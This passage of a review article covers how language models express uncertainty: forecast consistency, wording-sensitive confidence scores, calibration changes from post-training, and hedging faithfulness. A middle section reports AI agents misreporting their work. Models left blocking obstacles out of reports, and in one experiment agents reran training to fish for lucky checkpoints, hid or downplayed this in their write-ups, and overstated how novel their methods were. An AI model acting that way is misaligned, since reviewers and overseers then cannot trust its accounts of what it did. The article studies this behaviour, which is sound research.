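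Some failures must come from random variation, since a model may forecast 48% in one run and 50% in the next. But the variation would have to be large to explain them all. By a rough calculation, repeated forecasts near 50% would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points to fail the negation test 58% of the time by chance, though less would be enough near 0 or 100%. Asking each version of a question several times would show whether o1-mini's forecasts vary that much or whether the wording shifts them.

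Paleka and colleagues also found that more inconsistent models tended to forecast less accurately. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a model that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The average size of a model's violations across all ten rules correlated with its Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions.

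The correlations varied widely by rule. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for conditional probability, and 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. The −0.36 was for news questions, where models that broke the negation rule more tended to forecast slightly better.

Consistency and accuracy are related partly because stronger models do better on both. Error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency was a somewhat better guide to forecasting skill than MMLU error rates, at least among the few models tested, all from 2024.

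A model can also be consistent without being accurate. A model that assigns 50% to every event passes the negation and paraphrase tests. Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by replacing them with the prices a trader would set, such as 0.604 and 0.396 in the example above. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

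The effect on accuracy would have been hard to detect anyway. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the second forecast implies a probability of 0.5 for the claim. Replacing 0.7 and 0.5 with their midpoint, 0.6, lowers the average Brier score by a quarter of the squared gap, or only 0.01.

### Confidence scores that change with the wording

Even if a model gives the same answer to a reworded prompt, its measured confidence in that answer can change. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested five ways of estimating confidence on nine models, including GPT-4o, using factual questions from four datasets. The methods were:

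- the average token probability of the answer
- a version of that probability rescaled to fit past right and wrong answers
- the model's stated confidence
- the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true
- the output of a separate classifier trained to predict whether answers are correct.

Xia and colleagues kept each question fixed and made mild changes to the instructions around it, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". When they asked the model to state its confidence, they made similarly mild changes to that request. On one question about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence in its answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, and the probability of "True" ranged from 0.38 to 1.00.

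Some of the variation in stated confidence may come from the response scales, which included numbers from 0 to 10 and phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain". But a user who sees a single figure cannot tell how much it depends on the scale.

Xia and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and varied the answer. A good confidence score should stay the same for "Ovary" and "The ovary." and change for an answer with a different meaning. On a biology question whose accepted answer was the ovary, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 0.90 for each phrasing of the right answer and 0.95 for the fallopian tube. These add up to 1.85, but the probabilities of two answers that can't both be right should add up to at most 1. The average token probability varied with wording, ranging from 0.44 to 0.80 across phrasings of the right answer.

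No method did well on every test. The probability of "True" had the highest AUROC, but it was sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The rescaled probability and the trained classifier varied little with wording, but they also varied little between answers with different meanings. Both did worse than random numbers on this last measure, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because random numbers score some points simply by varying.

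Xia and colleagues use a simulation to explain how a score can rank answers well without depending on their content. Each of 100,000 questions has its own difficulty, which sets the chance that an answer is correct. A score that reflects only this difficulty has an AUROC of 0.83 and almost no calibration error, because easy questions get more right answers. The score would help a user decide which questions to worry about, but it would be the same for two conflicting answers to one question.

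The study covers only methods that score one answer at a time, so it doesn't show whether agreement among samples is more stable when the wording changes. Researchers could test this by drawing twenty samples for each wording and comparing the share that agree.

### What the final answer leaves out

A reasoning model may consider both 1961 and 1962 in its chain of thought and then reply "1961". If the model found a good reason to reject 1962, the reply loses little by leaving it out. If the model never resolved the question, the user still gets a definite answer.

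Reading a model's reasoning trace would reveal its doubts if the model wrote them down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A trace may therefore contain no record of doubt.

The gap between a model's working and its answer matters more when the model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task and then writing a report. The user may read one page about many hours of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models often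 had the information they needed to report the problem.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clearer case from an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for training a model further after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, mainly by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

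Both models were trained repeatedly in almost the same way, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Reporting only the best score therefore makes a lucky result look typical.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. In its working, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some measurements, while Sol left them out of its write-up.

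Both models also exaggerated how new their methods were, even where their reasoning showed they had built on existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A program that searched the write-ups for contradictory sentences could find nothing wrong, because the conflict was between the write-ups and the models' reasoning.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) found overstated success in a different set-up, in which six agents, each responsible for a stage of research, attempted four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. Overstating success was one of six problems that recurred across the attempts, but four attempts are too few to estimate how common it is.

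### Conflicting beliefs or no settled belief?

A model that gives two birth years for the same person might hold two conflicting beliefs, with the wording of the question affecting which one comes up. Or it might have no settled belief and guess each time. Here a belief means an answer that stays the same when someone repeats the question and that also shapes the model's answers to related questions.

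The entropy formula from the previous section can help distinguish these cases if the wording of the question, W, takes the place of the model version:

H(Y) = average of H(Y | W) + I(Y; W).

Suppose a researcher asks for a politician's birth year using two wordings equally often, and half of all the answers are 1961 and half are 1962. If each wording produces both years equally often, the wording makes no difference and all the entropy is in the first term. If one wording always produces 1961 and the other always produces 1962, all the entropy is in the mutual information, and semantic entropy calculated from either wording alone would be zero.

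Answers that vary when the same wording is repeated suggest that the model has no settled belief. Stable but different answers to the two wordings fit conflicting beliefs better, especially if each year also affects the model's other answers. A model that answered 1961 might also say that the politician was 20 in 1981, and one that answered 1962 might say 19. This would count as evidence only if the researcher asked about the age in a conversation that didn't include the birth year, because otherwise the model could just subtract.

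A language model may hold conflicting beliefs because its training texts disagree with each other. Training to predict text does not require the model to reconcile these texts, or to make its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1. A question phrased like a news report may therefore get a different answer from one phrased like an encyclopedia entry. The model could have a stable forecast for each wording even though the two forecasts are incompatible.

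For obscure facts, the evidence suggests guessing without a settled belief more than a conflict between sources. Both sentences were false in most of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, as with Freeman's birth year. Missing information also seems to matter. When Mündler and colleagues gave models search results along with questions, the share of answers flagged as contradictory fell from 18.2% to 12.7% for ChatGPT and from 38.0% to 21.5% for Llama 2. Many of the remaining contradictions arose when the search results were irrelevant or lacked the necessary fact.

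This evidence isn't decisive, because a model with two conflicting beliefs might also adopt whichever answer the search results supported. False beliefs can also come from false sources. The forecasting results don't settle the question either, because with only one forecast per wording, we can't tell a stable difference from random variation.

The omissions in the agents' write-ups are a different problem. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned its repeated runs, but it had already stated in its working why it was repeating them, so the omission can be explained without missing knowledge or a second belief. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. A reviewer can find the omission without settling that question, but only with access to the transcript as well as the write-up.

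## Whether the spread of answers matches accuracy

A user who could see the whole answer distribution instead of one draw from it would learn that the model gives 1961 a probability of 55% and 1962 a probability of 30%. The user could read those percentages as each answer's chance of being correct only if they were calibrated, meaning that leading answers with 55% of the probability are right about 55% of the time. Semantic entropy's AUROC of nearly 0.8 shows that agreement can help rank answers, but it doesn't show that the percentages are calibrated.

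### Multiple-choice questions before and after post-training

Companies usually build a chat model in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions or earn rewards, which produces a *post-trained model*. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model.

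When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published calibration plots for the model before and after post-training, using part of the MMLU exam. Each question has four options, and OpenAI used the model's probabilities for the letters A to D as its confidence. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated this comparison with six pairs of open-weight models. It also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat format, the hidden markers that divide a conversation into turns. The table shows expected calibration error on MMLU.

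| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training added 0.13 to the error on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 points, respectively. The increase in error ranged from 0.02 for the larger Llama to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma, so "post-training" is too broad a category to explain its size. *SupportCal* (2026) reports the same general pattern on a set of medical exam questions.

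A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so next-token training directly adjusts its probability. Open questions are harder because one answer can be worded in hundreds of ways, and a base model isn't trained to group them by meaning.

### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether base models are calibrated on open questions anyway. They take the probability of the largest meaning class as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if, for every confidence level c,

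P(the largest class is right, given that its probability is c) = c.

This definition concerns the most common answer, but a user sees only one sampled answer. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and one of the two is always right. The most common answer is right 70% of the time, but a single sampled answer is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, because the model sometimes gives the less common one.

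### Why predicting text could produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts with the quantity that training minimises. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its leading meaning a probability of 0.7, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. One could multiply the probability of every string with that meaning by 6/7, and of every other string by 4/3, which would give totals of 0.6 and 0.4. The average loss would change by

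0.6 ln(7/6) − 0.4 ln(4/3) ≈ −0.023.

The adjusted model would therefore predict the text slightly better. If the model were underconfident, the opposite adjustment would help. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in the leading meaning would lower its loss. They also prove a version for approximately calibrated models.

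To apply this to real models, they assume that training has already made any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is a conjecture, but it is plausible because developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. An earlier theorem supports a weaker claim. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments would improve a slightly larger network that has the lowest possible loss for its size, but real training may not find such a network.

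The adjustment also has to be easy, which is not obvious for a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "London" (0.1) or "It's" (0.4), and that "It's" leads to Paris half the time and to London otherwise. Paris then has a total probability of 0.7. To lower this to 0.6, the model must reduce "Paris" to 0.43, raise "London" to 0.13 and raise "It's" to 0.44. "It's" rises because its multiplier is the average of the multipliers for Paris (6/7) and London (4/3).

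To compute that last figure, the model must forecast, before it produces the first token, how often "It's" will lead to Paris. The forecast is about the model's own behaviour, so the model could make it without having learned the capital of France. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from such forecasts, but not that training would produce this circuit.

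If the conjectures hold, a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing.

### Direct answers from base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the spread of a model's answers matches its accuracy in over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions from one of four datasets. Two contain maths problems, the grade-school GSM8K and the mostly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2, and two contain factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, extracted a short answer from each, and grouped the short answers by meaning.

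Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, and answering in a phrase or a sentence made little difference. Calibration error did not fall as models became more accurate, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model can get most questions wrong and still be calibrated if its answers vary enough to match its low accuracy.

Most of the post-trained models were overconfident. Their samples agreed more often than their accuracy justified.

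### Why reasoning first breaks the match

The base models were calibrated when they answered maths problems immediately, but poorly calibrated and underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning. This is surprising because most of the literature is about overconfidence.

This happens because a vote over many answers can be more accurate than a single answer. Suppose each chain of thought reaches the right answer 60% of the time, and the mistakes scatter over many wrong answers. Among 50 samples, the right answer will almost always be the most common, so the most common answer's accuracy is close to 1 even though the model's confidence is 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a weak plurality.

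In this example, a user who reads a single draw sees a correct answer 60% of the time, which matches the confidence of 0.6. The model is underconfident only when that confidence is compared with the accuracy of a vote whose result the user never sees.

Post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems, so reasoning does not always shift calibration in the same direction. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that turning on a model's reasoning mode makes its wrong answers match more often, which would push towards overconfidence.

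Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's inability to predict its own answer before it has done the working. To test this, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. The adapter's task was to skip the reasoning or phrasing and immediately output the final answer that the original model would have reached, right or wrong. They trained it on 50 of the model's own answers to each GSM8K question and held out 2,000 questions for testing. Its score was

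gap = average of −log q(answer) − H,

where q is the probability the adapter gives to an answer sampled from the original model, and H is the semantic entropy of the original model's answers. The gap is zero if the adapter predicts the spread perfectly.

Five models and three answer styles gave 15 results. The calibration error was small where the gap was small. Both were large for chain of thought and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. I would put more weight on the smallest model's result than on the overall correlation, because chain of thought differs from direct answering in many ways that could affect calibration.

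 That exception is still only one result, from one family of models on one dataset.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on harder maths problems. They checked whether a model's majority answer was more likely to be right when the model strongly favoured particular first tokens before it began reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROC averaged 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. After reinforcement learning it was 0.32, so the model tended to favour particular first tokens more strongly on the problems it went on to fail. These results are compatible with the adapter test, because the first token of a solution is often a word such as "To", whose probability gives little information about the final answer, while an adapter can use everything the network computes from the question.

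### What post-training changes

Rewarding right answers can train a model to stop varying its answers, even when it is uncertain. Suppose the best a model can do on some type of question is to give A a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If each right answer earns one point, the model scores highest by always answering A, which earns an average of 0.6 points per question instead of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Repeated samples then always agree, although A is still right only 60% of the time. A single answer is right more often than before, but the user can no longer detect the uncertainty by sampling again.

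Training runs show this sharpening. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on maths problems raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became overconfident even in wrong answers. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), overconfidence grew when an extra term in the training objective discouraged varied output and shrank when the term encouraged it, which suggests that the loss of variety is part of the cause.

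According to the theory, supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example responses, should harm calibration less because it also minimises cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

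*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B, using the same data for each method. Supervised training produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning both made calibration worse. The DPO set-up was unusual, though, because the rejected response for trivia and grade-school maths was an empty string. On those tasks, DPO trained the model to prefer the right answer to no answer, rather than to a wrong one.

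Other evidence is less favourable to supervised fine-tuning. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo2 on TriviaQA after successive stages of post-training and found that every post-training method impaired calibration. They measured confidence by average token probability instead of agreement between samples. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), supervised fine-tuning alone raised the number of confident errors in one series of models from 63 to 258, or from 0.28% to 1.16% of answers.

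Counting confident errors does not measure calibration. A model that gives 99% confidence to 5,000 answers and gets 50 of them wrong is calibrated, and so is one that gives 99% confidence to 20,000 answers and gets 200 wrong. The Olmo2 result is a more serious challenge to the theory, but it could still be consistent with it. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss on its own examples, and if those are mostly chat replies, the theory does not predict calibration on trivia.

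In the conference version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues write that "instruction-tuning procedures" break calibration, whereas in the preprint's abstract they attributed this to reinforcement learning. The new wording fits the Olmo2 results better, but it is broader than their theory, which gives no reason to expect supervised fine-tuning to harm calibration on the kind of questions it covers.

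Post-training can make a model's confidence less well calibrated, and the base model's probabilities can sometimes correct this. Tan and colleagues measured confidence in a post-trained model's answer by the average probability that the base model assigned to the answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, this cut the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the errors for the two models were still 0.25 and 0.32. The method also requires access to the base model, which users of most commercial chatbots do not have.

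Changing the reward can also reduce the damage. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes training that rewards correct samples for agreeing with the other samples and incorrect ones for disagreeing with them. The training made confidence based on semantic entropy better calibrated.

### A challenge from longer answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between samples stays calibrated in post-trained and reasoning models, even when they write long solutions. This conflicts with Nakkiran and colleagues' results on both post-training and chain of thought. The study covers 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of science and maths questions. On the hardest set, GPQA, the reasoning models averaged about 4,200 tokens per response.

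Müller and colleagues also extended the GPT-4 plots to these models. Many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. The reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability more. A reasoning model can do this even if agreement between its samples is well calibrated, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning trace before it. That probability can be close to 1 even if another trace would have led to a different letter.

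The paper's evidence for calibrated agreement is weaker than its title suggests. Its main summary statistic is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when the two don't match. If accuracy were always half of confidence, the correlation would still be 1.

The same measure could also hide the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, ten times. Suppose every judgement shared by more than half the samples were right and every other judgement were wrong. With judgements grouped by agreement into ten equal bins, the correlation would be 0.87, even though judgements with 60% agreement were right 100% of the time. However, Müller and colleagues say that their calibration plots show a close match, and those plots are better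 evidence than the correlation.

Other results for post-trained models are much worse. Tan and colleagues found calibration errors between 0.19 and 0.52 for semantic entropy, across three models and five datasets. Part of this error may come from converting entropy, which is not a probability, into a confidence between 0 and 1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a result that doesn't depend on this conversion. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, whereas a calibrated model would be wrong at most 20% of the time. Müller and colleagues also used GPQA, but with different models and a different question format, so their finding may not hold in other set-ups.

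### What calibration cannot guarantee

Calibration is measured on average over a set of questions, so a model can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident on some of them. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to a set of questions, half about famous politicians and half about obscure ones. If it is right on 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, it is calibrated on the whole set, but a user who asks only about obscure politicians would find it overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model should be calibrated on each of several kinds of question if it can easily tell them apart, but their argument does not cover every group of questions that might matter to a user.

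For a single question, *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the expected squared error of an estimate from n samples into two parts:

p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²,

where p is the model's true probability of giving the answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For 1961, with p = 0.55 and 20 samples, the first part is 0.012. The second is 0.20 if the year is right and 0.30 if it is wrong. More samples shrink only the first part, which is already small.

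Temperature matters too, because the theory concerns the probabilities the model learned in training, which correspond to sampling at temperature 1. If a calibrated model splits 60% to 40% between two single-token answers, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to 69% and 31%, which makes the model overconfident. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, criticize the common practice of fixing the temperature in advance and instead adjust it to improve calibration.

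The theory also predicts that a model's answers will match those found in text like its training data, and those answers can be false. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their account to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most texts repeat a myth, a model that predicts text well will repeat it too, and its samples will agree with each other.

Sampling more answers and taking the most common one helps only when the right answer is already the most probable. In that case, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that the chance of choosing a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of samples. Answers can agree just as much when a wrong answer is the most probable, so samples alone cannot show how far to trust the agreement. That requires testing the model on questions with known answers, similar to those the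 user plans to ask.

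## Whether the wording of an answer matches the spread of answers

Even a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities could mislead its users, because they see only the words of its answer. Researchers have measured how often models add hedges such as "I think", and whether the hedged answers are the uncertain ones.

### Scoring a hedge

Yona and colleagues split a response into assertions, the separate claims it makes, and compare each claim's decisiveness with the model's intrinsic confidence in it. For a response with n assertions,

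faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

The table applies this to the birth-year example, in which 11 of 20 samples gave 1961, six gave 1962 and three gave 1955. The decisiveness figure for "probably" comes from human ratings that *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used to score wording. The other decisiveness figures are assumptions.

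| Answer | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1961" | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "Probably 1961" | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| "I think 1961, but I'm not sure" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| "In the early 1960s" | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Either 1961 or 1962" | 0.50 for each year | 0.55 and 0.30 | 0.88 |

The last answer scores lower than "I think 1961, but I'm not sure", although it gives the user more information. The formula gives no credit for naming alternatives, which Kirchhof and colleagues want a model to do when it summarizes its own answers.

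Unnecessary hedging lowers the score as much as missing hedging does. If all 20 samples had given 1961, the unhedged answer would score 1 and "I think 1961, but I'm not sure" would score 0.50.

Because the formula averages over claims, safe claims can hide a doubtful one. Suppose the model replies "He was a politician, born in 1961", and every sample agrees that he was a politician. The gaps are 0 and 0.45, so the score rises from 0.55 to 0.775, though the model states the year just as confidently as before. Yona and colleagues avoided this problem by testing short answers that usually make only one claim.

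### Matching the samples or the facts

A user might prefer wording that matches the chance that an answer is right. Yona and colleagues give two reasons for matching the model's confidence instead. One is that a model often can't distinguish its true claims from its false ones. If such a model gets 60% of obscure questions right, calibrated wording would hedge every answer equally, which helps the user no more than a constant confidence score.

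Their other reason is honesty. A model trained on conspiracy forums might be very confident of a falsehood, and a heavy hedge would then misrepresent that confidence. This reason is less persuasive from the user's side, because someone who asks about the world would be better off with the hedge, even if it misrepresents the model.

The practical advantage of faithfulness is that developers can measure it without knowing the right answers. A faithful model would hedge answers that another run might contradict, but it would not hedge a mistake it makes every time.

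### Who decides how certain a sentence sounds

In principle, decisiveness is a reader's judgement. Asking people to rate thousands of answers would be slow, so researchers use a language model to rate them, giving it a few rated examples as a guide. In one example from Yona and colleagues, a claim about a television episode gets a decisiveness of 0.8 when "I think" comes before it. If the answer says the event happened in either the first or the second episode, each possibility gets 0.5.

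To check their judge, Gemini Ultra, they added hedges such as "highly likely" to 100 answers and reported that its scores generally agreed with a survey of the probabilities people attach to such phrases. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same scoring set-up on 300 hedged answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings. MetaFaith's own set-up, which used a different prompt and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached 0.67.

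A newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better still. Gani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 for short hedged answers but only 0.63 for longer passages. Scores are therefore more reliable for short answers than for paragraphs of reasoning.

### Correcting for how confident a model is

A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. On one of the datasets that Yona and colleagues used, the most confident model had an average confidence of about 0.8, so it could have scored about 0.8 on faithfulness without ever hedging.

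They therefore condition the score on confidence by sorting answers into ten confidence bins, averaging the faithfulness within each bin, and averaging the ten results with equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95. These scores average 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

A score above 0.5 does not show that a model hedges the right answers. If a model made every answer sound 50% certain, the gap would range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25, so the model would score 0.75. Yona and colleagues write that choosing decisiveness at random also gives 0.5, but that is true only if each choice is either 0 or 1. Levels drawn evenly from the whole range would score about 0.67.

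The score therefore needs a second measure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence. A model that hedges everything equally would show no such correlation.

### Chat models in 2024

Yona and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemini (Nano, Pro and Ultra) and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They used 932 questions each from Natural Questions and PopQA, which asks about people and works that are often obscure. They removed ambiguous questions and compared each model's greedy answer with its 20 sampled answers.

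With plain instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. None of them hedged at all, even on questions where their samples often contradicted each other. The researchers then tried three other prompts:

- Asking for a vaguer answer when the model was unsure of the details made almost no difference, with scores from 0.51 to 0.54.
- Asking the model to hedge when it was uncertain raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study. On Natural Questions it scored 0.59.
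- Adding examples of good hedging, written separately for each model, raised GPT-4 Turbo to 0.63 on PopQA but left Gemini Ultra at 0.53.

Even the best result is below the 0.75 that a model would get by making every answer sound 50% certain. When the models did hedge, their hedges were only weakly related to their confidence. They expressed doubt about some answers on which the samples agreed, and stated others without any doubt even though the samples conflicted.

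Asking a model to hedge could change its answer as well as how firmly it stated that answer. When a model was given plain instructions and asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, it answered Harold Pinter. When the prompt included examples of hedging, it answered "probably Alex van Warmerdam".

The low correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings does not affect the main finding, because it is easy to see when an answer contains no hedge. It could have made the hedges look less related to confidence than they were, but Liu and colleagues used a better judge and also found little relation. Across datasets and prompts, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was below 0.25 for 14 of their 16 models.

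### Prompts about self-knowledge

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered up to 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, covering general knowledge, science, maths and common sense. When the models weren't asked to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four simple requests chosen for each dataset, the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. No single wording worked best for every model.

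Some of the scores behind these averages are too low to be explained by wording. If all ten confidence bins contain answers, even the worst wording scores about 0.2. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset and a small Olmo model scored 0.08 on another, probably because some bins were empty. Gani and colleagues point out that the score penalises models whose confidence stays within a narrow range, even if their wording matches it perfectly.

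The same problem weakens the study's claim that methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy reduce faithfulness. Two such methods produced scores between 0.10 and 0.29, more than half of them below 0.2. The methods may have changed how the models hedged, but the size of the fall is not good evidence that they did.

MetaFaith, the method proposed by Liu and colleagues, draws on the psychology of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Its most successful version is a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. The prompt describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and includes examples of hedging phrases. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten such prompts, so that the results would not depend on the wording of a single prompt.

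The researchers also tried the hedging phrases without the claims about self-awareness, to find out which part of the prompt mattered. The table shows scores on PopQA. Where it gives a range, the two figures are for the two writers' prompts.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging phrases only | Phrases and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
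| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The phrases alone account for half to about three quarters of the improvement. Averaged over all ten datasets, the full prompts scored up to 0.30 higher than no request and up to 0.24 higher than a simple request, with little effect on accuracy. Human annotators preferred answers from the full prompts to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

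These changes in the models' writing are real, and people liked them. But none of the PopQA scores exceeds 0.75, so we can't conclude from them that the models hedge more strongly when they are less certain. A model could have made much of the same gain by hedging more often, regardless of its confidence. Prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas training can reward faithful hedges directly.

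### Hesitation in reasoning models

A reasoning model's trace may contain hundreds of remarks such as "wait" or "I'm not sure", which look like the hedges missing from earlier chat models. Gani and colleagues tested whether these remarks vary with the model's confidence. They used seven open-weight models (7 billion to 671 billion parameters) and five datasets covering competition maths, graduate-level questions, expert questions, legal reasoning and short stories that require several steps of inference.

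Two traces for the same question rarely have matching steps, so one can't simply check whether a second trace contradicts the first. Gani and colleagues instead split each trace at its blank lines and estimated confidence at each step in three ways:

- The *hidden-state score* starts from the probabilities of the tokens in a step, weighting them by how closely the network's internal states link that step to the previous one. It then mixes 40% of the result with 60% of the running score from earlier steps.
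- The *token score* measures how sharply the model's probabilities favour a few of the possible next tokens.
- The *resampling score* goes back to the start of a step, generates ten new continuations, and counts the share that are consistent with the original.

To isolate the effect of learning to reason, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives averages before and after this training, with confidence measured by the hidden-state score.

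| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, competition maths | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
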